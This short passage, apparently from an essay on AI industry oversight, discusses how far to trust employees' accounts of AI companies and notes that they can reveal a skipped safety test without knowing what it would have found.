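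An employee's account still needs checking, because the employee may hold a grudge against the company, or may have misunderstood a decision or seen only part of it. A regulator can use the account to request a specific document or interview specific colleagues, but a journalist or researcher may have to decide whether to believe it without seeing the records. Employees can also tell us more about what a company did than about whether its models are safe. For example, they can reveal that the company skipped a test, but they may know no better than anyone else what the test would have found.
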